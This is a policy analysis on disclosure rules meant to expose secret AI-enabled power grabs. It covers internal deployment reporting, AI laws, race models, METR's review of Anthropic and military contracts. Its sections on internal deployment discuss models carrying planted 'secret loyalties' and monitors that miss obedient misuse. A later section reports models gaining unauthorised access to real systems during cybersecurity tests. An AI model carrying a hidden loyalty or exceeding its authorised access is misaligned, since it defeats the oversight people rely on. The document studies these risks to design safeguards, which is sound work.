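Fear of punishment seems to explain most of the success of the Brazilian audits. Avis and colleagues' model attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to the legal penalties mayors expected, and they found little evidence that better candidates or stronger electoral pressure explained it. In their simulations, raising those penalties by 10% reduced corruption by about 10%, while raising the chance of an audit by 10% reduced it by about 15% among first-term mayors and 9% among second-term ones. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but Olken's village results are consistent with them. Where the village head would face re-election within two years, the promise of an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%.

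The same simulations suggest that information alone may not deter people. Avis and colleagues considered a policy of telling every municipality about audits in neighboring municipalities. It had little effect, because some mayors would learn that they had been overestimating the risk of an audit.

Voters punished corrupt mayors and rewarded honest ones more strongly where there was local media. Ferraz and Finan estimated that in Brazilian towns with one AM radio station, a pre-election audit cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 points when auditors had found two violations. Mayors with a clean report and a local station gained 17 points, so honest officials had a reason to want coverage. News also travelled between towns, and municipalities with local media reduced their own corruption by 7.5% for each additional neighbour that had been audited. Towns with radio stations may differ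 from those without in other ways, but Ferraz and Finan's results held after controlling for income, education, urbanisation and political competition.

Transparency also needs an audience with both a reason to act and a means of doing so. Besides promising audits, Olken invited hundreds of people in some villages to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, yet overall missing spending barely changed. The invitations reduced the theft of wages, since workers knew what they had been paid and wanted the rest, but not the theft of sand and gravel, where each villager lost only a little. In other villages Olken added anonymous comment forms, which helped only when schools handed them out, because village leaders would have steered them towards their supporters.

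Hubbard cites an evaluation of a related Ugandan grant, which similarly found that publication worked only in communities that were literate and assertive enough to respond, and that officials could buy off the poorest ones. EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda*, a brief on a later experiment with performance information, reports that publicity made politicians work harder where a rival party was a real threat. The threshold was a margin of about 22 points, so the seat did not have to be very close. The information also had to come out well before the election, to give politicians time to improve and challengers time to decide to run.

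These results support giving information to bodies that can compel answers. An inspector who can refer a case to prosecutors seems to be more useful than many informed citizens who can do nothing until the next election. Publicity still helps by pressuring the inspector and the prosecutor to do their jobs.

### What these studies cannot show about coups

None of this research measures covert attempts to seize a state. Apart from the comparison of regimes, it mostly concerns kickbacks, false invoices and idle legislators, in places where courts could still convict officials and elections could still remove them. A successful power grab would disable both of those sanctions. The threat of legal punishment accounted for most of the effect in Brazil, but a plotter who expects to control the courts has less reason to fear it than a mayor who steals road money.

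The audit programmes also had the advantage that inspectors answered to someone above the people they inspected. In Brazil, federal auditors examined mayors, and in Olken's experiment, central government auditors examined village heads. The plotters in Forethought's scenarios include presidents, who have nobody above them in the executive. Legislatures and courts would have to supply the outside authority, and neither programme tested whether they could do so against a head of state.

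Even a partial reduction in theft is worth having, because cutting missing road money by three-tenths saves that share of the money. In Brazil, an earlier audit reduced corruption by 8%. If a disclosure rule reduced attempted coups by the same proportion, 92% of the attempts would still go ahead, and one success could be permanent. The 8% figure also should not go into the five-step model, because it measures how much less officials stole rather than how often someone stopped them.

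Mayors in Brazil also had years to learn from their own audits and their neighbours'. Plotters would have few examples to learn from, so a disclosure rule might deter them less at first. The researchers could measure hidden conduct independently, by digging up a road or comparing two sets of accounts, but no comparable check exists for plots that nobody discovered. The experiments also did not test whether disclosure gives early warning, because they exposed only what officials had done, not what they had become able to do.

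In other ways, the null results could understate how well disclosure would work against a coup. Mexican voters changed their opinion of the municipal government only when the reported corruption was extreme, apparently because they already assumed a fair amount of it. Hardly anyone assumes that the army's software secretly obeys a company executive, so news that it does should change more minds. Officers, legislators and judges would most need to hear it, since each can do far more than a single voter and would lose a great deal if the plot succeeded.

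The findings apply best to plots inside companies. A developer, like a Brazilian municipality, is subject to a state with its own inspectors and prosecutors, and the developer's executives can lose their contracts or go to prison. But inspectors would need stronger evidence than the missing paperwork that auditors mostly found in the villages Olken studied.

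## Disclosing how AI companies use their own models

If an AI company's chief executive planted a secret loyalty in a model, the best evidence would be the company's internal records of who used its models, what they used them for and who checked the work.

Charnock and colleagues sort possible disclosures about internal deployment into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They chose the items mostly out of concern about accidents and misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Some items would therefore reveal much more than others about a person who misuses a model that works as intended.

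### What outsiders could learn about a plot

Under capabilities, developers would report test scores and say whether each internal model belongs to the same family as a public one. If investigators found a secret loyalty in one model, this information would help them identify other models that might have inherited it.

Developers would also report how they divide their internal inference, the computing power they use to run models for their own work. Charnock and colleagues ask for the share that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month. They describe this as a comparison with public models, but under their own definition a public model can also count as internally deployed. The share going to unreleased models would be more useful for detecting a power grab. If it rose from 10% to 70%, most of the company's internal inference would be running on models that outsiders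 cannot test.

Outsiders who knew the share would still know little about what the computing power was used for. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 100,000 AI researchers. An executive who secretly took 0.4% of it could run 400 of them, and a report rounded to the nearest whole percent might not change.

The usage category covers which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering and how much of the training pipeline humans review. The length of unsupervised runs indicates how many people could notice a plot, though long runs aren't suspicious in themselves. If models need steering every few minutes, a large secret project needs many human helpers, any of whom could talk, whereas one person might manage the project alone with models that can run for days.

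Human review is probably the most useful item here, because a secret loyalty normally has to enter a model through the code, data and settings that produce it. But a high review rate can mislead. If a company makes 10,000 changes a month and human experts review 99% of them, 100 still go through without review, and a plotter may need only a few. Outsiders should ask which changes are not reviewed, and whether the person proposing a change can choose the reviewer. Charnock and colleagues also ask for the review methods, which might cover some of this.

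Safety mitigations include monitoring systems, logs of interactions and tests in which the company tries to defeat its own safeguards. A monitor designed to detect disobedient models may flag nothing when a model obediently helps an executive plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. Logs are more promising because they also record the executive's instructions, as long as they cover his own sessions and someone outside his control can read them.

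The governance category includes prohibited uses, staff policies and, most importantly here, who has access. Charnock and colleagues say that access information would help outsiders judge how concentrated control over powerful internal systems is. A model open to a dozen executives has far fewer potential witnesses to misuse than one open to 3,000 engineers. Companies may also restrict access to make theft harder, so a sudden restriction would justify questions but not much more. The number of people with access could also leave out the most important privileges, such as permission to use a version without safeguards or to switch off the logs.

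Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will resist reporting everything, and pick four disclosures to start with:

- which worrying model behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' capabilities broadly differ from those of public ones
- what safety mitigations are in place
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

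The shortlist omits access, autonomy and the share of computing power. This selection makes sense as a way to win companies' cooperation, because little of what it covers is sensitive or hard to report. A shortlist meant to guard against power grabs should keep human review and add access, which companies can easily report as a headcount. Even the human-review figures might not be made public, since Charnock and colleagues suggest that private summaries to regulators may suit them better.

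They also argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This is plausible for an ordinary company, but someone who expects to control the regulators has much less to fear from filing a false report.

### Which models to cover, and whom to tell

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment more narrowly. Their definition excludes a model once customers can use it, even if the company still uses it to train successors. Charnock and colleagues call models available only inside the company "unreleased models" and treat them as a related but separate problem. A rule aimed at power grabs needs to cover internal use of both released and unreleased models, since unreleased models are the ones that can give a small group exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

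Stix and colleagues consider two main threats, loss of control over AI and undetected accumulation of power. They worry that a company whose AI rapidly improves itself could disrupt democratic institutions while outsiders knew little about it. One of their remedies is targeted transparency, in which the company gives critical information only to selected people. Before using a model internally, the company would write a system card describing the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures. It would then share the card with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

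The card has an advantage over quarterly reports because it would exist before anyone used the model. A company can also say more to a small cleared audience than to the public.

The choice of recipients is weaker because the staff work for the company's chief executive and the agencies usually answer to the president or prime minister. These leaders are among the people most likely to attempt a secret power grab. Informing both groups gives some protection against either leader acting alone, but not against the two acting together. Adding legislators from several parties, as Forethought recommends, would make the recipients harder for one leader to control. Stix and colleagues also suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for transparency. This would give companies a reason to cooperate but could make them more dependent on the executive branch.

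### What the law requires

Of three similar state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force as of December 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's amendments aligned its act with California's law. Many of the Illinois act's duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

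SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also publish a transparency report for each new model they deploy. Because the law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, they don't have to publish a report for a model used only inside the company.

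Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. California's SB 53 rules out that reading, but it requires developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

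Wilson Sonsini notes that all three state laws require such summaries every quarter or on another agreed schedule. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would do the same. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act, takes a different approach.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What developers report about internal use | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
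| California SB 53 | In force | Quarterly risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Quarterly risk summaries | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may inform other government bodies |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, many duties from 2028 | Quarterly risk summaries, plus an annual independent audit of compliance | The state emergency management agency; the public sees a redacted audit report |
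| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | How a model is used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | The EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Quarterly risk summaries, plus assessments of the largest developers at least every six months | The Commerce Department and any state attorneys general who opt in |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring companies to disclose the facts that would expose a secret loyalty, because a company would have to say that one model was helping to build the next. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify how much detail to give.

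Unlike the Californian law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one need only list holders of 50% or more. This could help officials see who owns a company, though a chief executive can control the models while owning very little of the business.

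The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would let auditors see unredacted material and require them to assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. A good auditor might notice if the chief executive could overrule those staff.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give outsiders the most power over internal use. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers and give them access to the necessary records, systems and employees. The verifiers would send each report to the government and the company simultaneously, so the company could not soften the government's copy first. The secretary of commerce could also suspend or restrict the internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and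 could apply the restriction to particular people, in principle including the company's own chief executive.

But a president's appointee would hold that power, and might use it against a company that resisted the president or decline to use it against an ally. The attorneys general provide a partial safeguard because some would belong to the opposition party. An earlier discussion draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 were among the laws the draft would affect most. Such a clause could end the states' own reporting systems if Congress passed it.

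### Does misuse by a company's leaders count?

The duties in the state laws and the federal bill depend mostly on what counts as a catastrophic risk, and all four texts define it in nearly the same way. A model must threaten to contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do at least one of the following:

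- help someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The list does not include seizing power or misuse by the developer's own leaders. A leader's plot counts only if it fits one of the listed descriptions, which has some odd results. Helping to make a biological weapon counts no matter who asks for it, but a cyberattack on the power grid that an executive personally supervises seems to fall outside the state laws, because a human is overseeing it. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover that attack, since it adds cyber weapons to the first item.

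A secret loyalty in the army's robots might count under all four texts, because the robots would be evading their user's control, but someone would still have to show that the robots threatened enough lives or property. An executive's use of AI to win an election dishonestly or outmanoeuvre the courts would probably not meet the definition, however much power he gained.

All four texts also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. This exclusion matters if a president erodes checks on his power while claiming legal authority, because the courts may still be deciding whether his conduct is lawful.

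SB 53 seems aimed at misbehavior by AI models rather than by the people who control them. It requires companies to address the risk that models will circumvent oversight, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this provision to concern about advanced AI evading safety controls. A company could therefore file complete and truthful quarterly summaries without mentioning that its chief executive alone directs the systems that train the next model.

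Incident reports would fill only part of this gap. Under the state laws, unauthorised modification of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so a company that discovered an engineer had planted a loyalty in a model would have to report it within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt. But if the chief executive had ordered the change, the company might regard it as authorised and not report it.

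The EU Code is broader, listing concentration of power and threats to democratic processes as examples of the wider risks that developers should consider. This gives the AI Office a basis for asking about a leader's misuse of AI, but does not require companies to report who controls their models.

A better-designed rule would require a company to disclose who has access to its models, what human review takes place and who can switch off logging, whether or not it sees a catastrophic risk. The company already knows these facts, and disclosing them would not depend on an executive assessing the danger he himself poses.

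### What companies disclosed in 2026

Some companies already describe their internal safeguards voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, has published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment. Charnock and colleagues report that this account covers how the company escalates problems and what its Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams do. A separate Raising Concerns Policy outlines how employees can raise issues.

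Outsiders could not have learned these details by testing a released model. But the details mainly help them judge whether the company would notice a misbehaving model. To judge the risk of a power grab, they would also want to know whether either team could investigate the chief executive, and where employees could report concerns about him.

Anthropic has allowed outsiders to check some of its claims. Along with Google, Meta and OpenAI, it took part in a pilot assessment of agents used inside the four companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, as the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. The report also describes an unreleased model as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which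 is the sort of comparison Charnock and colleagues want. Its section on deliberately engineered misalignment, which could include secret loyalties, takes up less than one of its 186 pages.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

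Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that were left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Readers of the public report could not have known this without the review. This is good evidence for giving an independent evaluator the full text, even when the public gets a redacted one.

The review had limits. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers were also examining whether models might turn against the company, rather than whether its leaders might use them to act against the state.

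Anthropic has since given METR much better access. In October it let six METR staff use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does, and it has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR was free to tell readers so and to publish its main conclusions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same assessment, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning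 threshold for automated research.

Preparing for an outside inspection can also help a company find incidents it had missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts how the company found a fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Anthropic had already announced the first three incidents, so it had no apparent reason to hide the fourth. If a company can overlook such an incident when it isn't trying to hide it, reports made without outside inspection are a weak safeguard against an executive who is hiding something.

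Securities filings are another route to disclosure. Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it normally files an S-1, a document that describes its business and the main risks to investors.

One advantage of securities law over the AI laws is that investors can sue a company and its directors over a materially false statement or omission in a filing, without waiting for a safety regulator or a prosecutor to act. Courts could therefore still examine what the company said even if the president controlled the regulators.

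The test for disclosure in an S-1 is whether a fact matters to investors. Evidence of a secret loyalty almost certainly would matter, since it could destroy the company's government business, but the number of people with access to an unreleased model or the share of training changes that humans review might not. A company that stays private does not have to file an S-1. Disclosure to shareholders is also an unreliable safeguard, because some might welcome a plan that made their company more powerful.

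## Disclosing capability levels against the security and race costs

Suppose the best public model can break into one in ten of an army's networks, while a company's unreleased model can break into six in ten. Officers who test their defences with the public model will think the networks are fairly safe, but anyone with access to the unreleased model could break into most of them. Nobody without that access would have a reason to prepare for such an attack.

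Defenders need to know how large such a lead is, and in which domains. They already know from Mills's reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. But "far more powerful" could describe a model that is better at programming or one that can break into most of the country's banks, and these require very different defences. Companies sometimes give more detail. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and reported a large jump in cyber capabilities. But this disclosure was voluntary, and an executive planning to misuse a model could withhold such results.

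### What rivals and attackers could learn

Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could learn about a new training run well before release from details of a model's family, and that figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy. If a company visibly shifted computing power to internal use, rivals might feel they had to automate their own research faster. Descriptions of safeguards could help outside attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them.

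Most of these costs come from disclosing how a company works, and a capability level reveals much less. From a score on a hacking test, a thief could learn which company is worth robbing but not how to get in, and could probably guess the target from the public models anyway. The score has some value to competitors, because once they know that a jump in capability is possible, they can spend money looking for it with less fear of finding nothing.

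In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) also distinguishes between kinds of openness. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly beneficial, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race around the time advanced AI arrives. A company with a narrow lead might then lose it by adopting any safety measure that caused a delay.

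This argument assumes that openness narrows the lead, which is likely if companies publish their methods but much less so if they publish only scores. It also assumes that a company with a wide lead would use the time to be careful. That depends on who runs the company, because an ambitious executive could use the time to plant a secret loyalty. Bostrom himself noted that openness may make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI.

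### Models of dangerous races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

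Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back when

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it takes 30% of full precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capabilities, a strong team is more careful because it will probably win anyway.

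The table applies the paper's formulas to a race between two teams. A higher μ means capability matters more to the outcome and cutting precautions matters less.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

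The paper is best known for concluding that information increases the danger. Much of that increase comes from teams learning their own capabilities. A disclosure rule would not affect this, because companies already test their own models, but it could change how much they know about their rivals. In the table, knowing more about rivals raises the risk when enmity is high or capability matters a lot, and lowers it from 56% to 42% when both are low. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can undermine the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

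The results depend on the assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything and that safety work always slows a team down. Neither assumption fits AI companies very well at present. They compete through a series of AI models, and a company whose latest one comes second can still sell it and try again. The fit would improve if AI sped up research so much that a small lead quickly became a large one. A more serious limitation for studying power grabs is that the race model counts it as a success when the winner builds a working AI and uses it to take over the state. The race model can therefore be used to estimate one downside of disclosure, but it leaves out the main benefit considered here, which is protection against secret power grabs.

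*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. The danger is usually greater when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. Revealing capabilities reduces competition between rivals who discover that they are far apart, but it gives those who discover that they are close more reason to cut corners on safety. Applied to companies, this suggests that disclosure is safest when one company has a long lead, which is also when outsiders most need to know about it.

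The hostility between rivals matters in other models too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state will not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately adversarial or the lagging state is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. Rivals who have no idea how wide the gap is would struggle to tell whether such a pact could work.

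*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, states keep arming even though an agreement would save them money. The argument depends on the same information both proving compliance and making the state easier to attack. For instance, an inspector who counts missiles at their launch sites also learns the locations an enemy would need to target them.

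A capability score is easier to disclose without helping an attacker, since it doesn't reveal the model's location or security measures. But outsiders who want to verify the score may need access to the model and the computers that run it, which could expose this information. A government can punish an inspector who leaks a company's secrets, while rival states inspecting each other have no higher authority to do this.

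### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outsider who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have missed that its progress was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that those models were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Data on internal models contradicted that reading, and including the most recent of those models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

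Even specialists had underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Some of this information was already public, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report.

METR had access to training metrics, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. It estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, though with substantial uncertainty.

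METR quotes Anthropic as describing its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions removed most of the best evidence. This race argument for secrecy is plausible, because METR had seen how much computing power Anthropic used for training in each domain. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's market position, and readers cannot tell how much that mattered.

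METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR's honesty have to rely on its judgement.

Legislators have not seen the evidence either. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

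Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He seems right, unless Anthropic doubts that the committee can keep a secret, a concern White did not raise. In the United States, Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

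The companies did give defenders the information they needed most. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, and the companies urged everyone to switch to them. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier. A bank can start the same migration without knowing how the attacks work.

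Partial disclosure still had costs. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements to calm fears about encryption. Attackers also learned that there was something to find. The two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that neither is far ahead in this field. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals have more reason to cut corners when neither is far ahead.

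Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication carried less risk. Publication also let outsiders check the work. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone with the code for the HAWK attack can run it and see whether it recovers the secret keys, though checking the AES result takes more expertise. The public cannot check the December findings in either of these ways.

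For some time, then, two companies and parts of the US government knew about weaknesses in widely used cryptography that almost nobody else knew about. Such exclusive knowledge would help a small group spy on its opponents. Nothing suggests that anyone misused it, and the companies say they restricted access to the findings. But they withheld the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long it stayed exclusive.

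Disclosing the month the weaknesses were discovered would probably help an attacker very little, although it might show competitors how fast the unreleased models were improving. Consulting the government about when to disclose is sensible if the weaknesses could affect national security, but it also gives the executive branch influence over when legislators and other countries find out. A confidential record of which officials learned of the weaknesses, and when, would let a legislative committee check that influence without helping attackers.

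### Delayed, coarse and partial disclosure

Companies can withhold some information without hiding a capability altogether. Each way of doing so protects something different.

| Remedy | What outsiders learn | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Full figures, but later | Plans for new models | The warning may come too late |
| Score bands | A rough level | The exact score | A band can hide how close a model is to a threshold |
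| Normalised figures | Change relative to a baseline | Absolute amounts, such as computing power | Growth does not show the size of a hidden lead |
| Levels without methods | What a model can do | How the company achieved it | Outsiders cannot check the claim themselves |

Charnock and colleagues propose giving details of model families to auditors and regulators first and to the public a little later. For capability levels, even a short delay can take up much of the time outsiders have to prepare before a model's release. If a company uses a model internally for five months before release and reports its capabilities after two, outsiders get three months to prepare. With a six-month delay they get none, because the model is already on sale. Delays also hide more as progress speeds up, so if the rate of improvement doubles, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a six-month delay did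 before.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies disclose their computing power in normalised or high-level summaries. A company might set last year's internal research computing at 100 and report this year's as 250, without revealing either amount. Rivals would learn that the company was expanding its research, but not whether it was ahead of them. Where even a summary would intensify the race, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies inform regulators or other third parties in confidence.

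Charnock and colleagues' shortlist includes a broad comparison of internal and public models. Disclosing it would give a better idea of a hidden lead, and defenders could use it to judge roughly how far to discount tests they had run with the public model. It would protect the company less than it seems, because rivals can also test the public model and use the comparison to estimate the internal model's level.

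Score bands can mislead even when accurate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

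A band from 1.5 to 2.5 would have given readers a better idea of this than a statement that the figure was below 2. Someone other than the company should set the bands before the results come in, and the company should say when an estimate falls near the edge of a band. Wide bands need not lose much information, since METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3. Any single figure can also lose its qualifications as people repeat it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as AI development at around twice the speed of a year earlier, but omitted that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

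Publishing levels without methods seems the most useful of these options against a power grab, because it can warn defenders promptly while giving rivals little help in catching up. But outsiders have to take the company's word for the level. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers one answer, in which evaluators get deep access to information that could help malicious actors or competitors, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

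Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this is enough. She argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Her objection applies more strongly to persuasion and strategic planning than to hacking, where a model either breaks into a test network or fails to. An evaluator's verdict on persuasion or planning depends heavily on the choice of test, so other experts would need to see the test before they could trust the result.

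## Publishing AI contracts with militaries and security agencies

Outsiders need to see a government's contract for an AI model to learn what the government has arranged to do with it, because a capability score only measures what the model could do.

A contract can set out which uses the supplier permits and who decides whether a new use is allowed. It can specify who may read the logs, and therefore whether anyone but the user could reconstruct how the AI was abused. It can also specify who may suspend the service, which would matter a great deal if a president used the army's AI against his opponents. The contract may also reveal that the company's engineers work alongside soldiers, which means some civilians could notice misuse.

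Even a complete contract would not show how officials use a model. Biddle recounts a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models to identify targets in Iran after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had banned them. No one could have learned this from reading the contract.

### How the Pentagon buys AI

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a public rulebook with standard clauses and procedures for disputes. Agencies usually buy AI under its rules for commercial products, as Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains. Anyone who knows the rulebook can guess many of the terms of such a contract without seeing it.

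The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from the rulebook. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, says the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate their own terms. GAO thinks this can attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work, but warns that it can reduce accountability and transparency. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often award the production work without a new competition. Its commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

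Spending databases list suppliers and amounts, but they can mislead. About half of the prototype money goes through consortia, which are groups of companies run by a management organisation, and the federal database often names that organisation as the supplier. One such organisation, Advanced Technology International, appears to have received $15.5 billion over four years, though it passed most of it on. GAO has asked the Pentagon to track how much each consortium receives, and considers the problem only partly fixed.

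The size of a contract is also a poor guide to its importance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If it spent the full $800 million over two years, the yearly amount would be only about 2% of its annual commitments under such agreements. Yet the prototypes from these four agreements became the basis for the AI tools now on its classified networks.

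A model can also reach the military through another company. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Claude ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, and that in such cases a private agreement between the two companies may govern how the military can use the model. A rule requiring developers to publish only their own government contracts would not cover those terms.

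### The dispute over "any lawful use"

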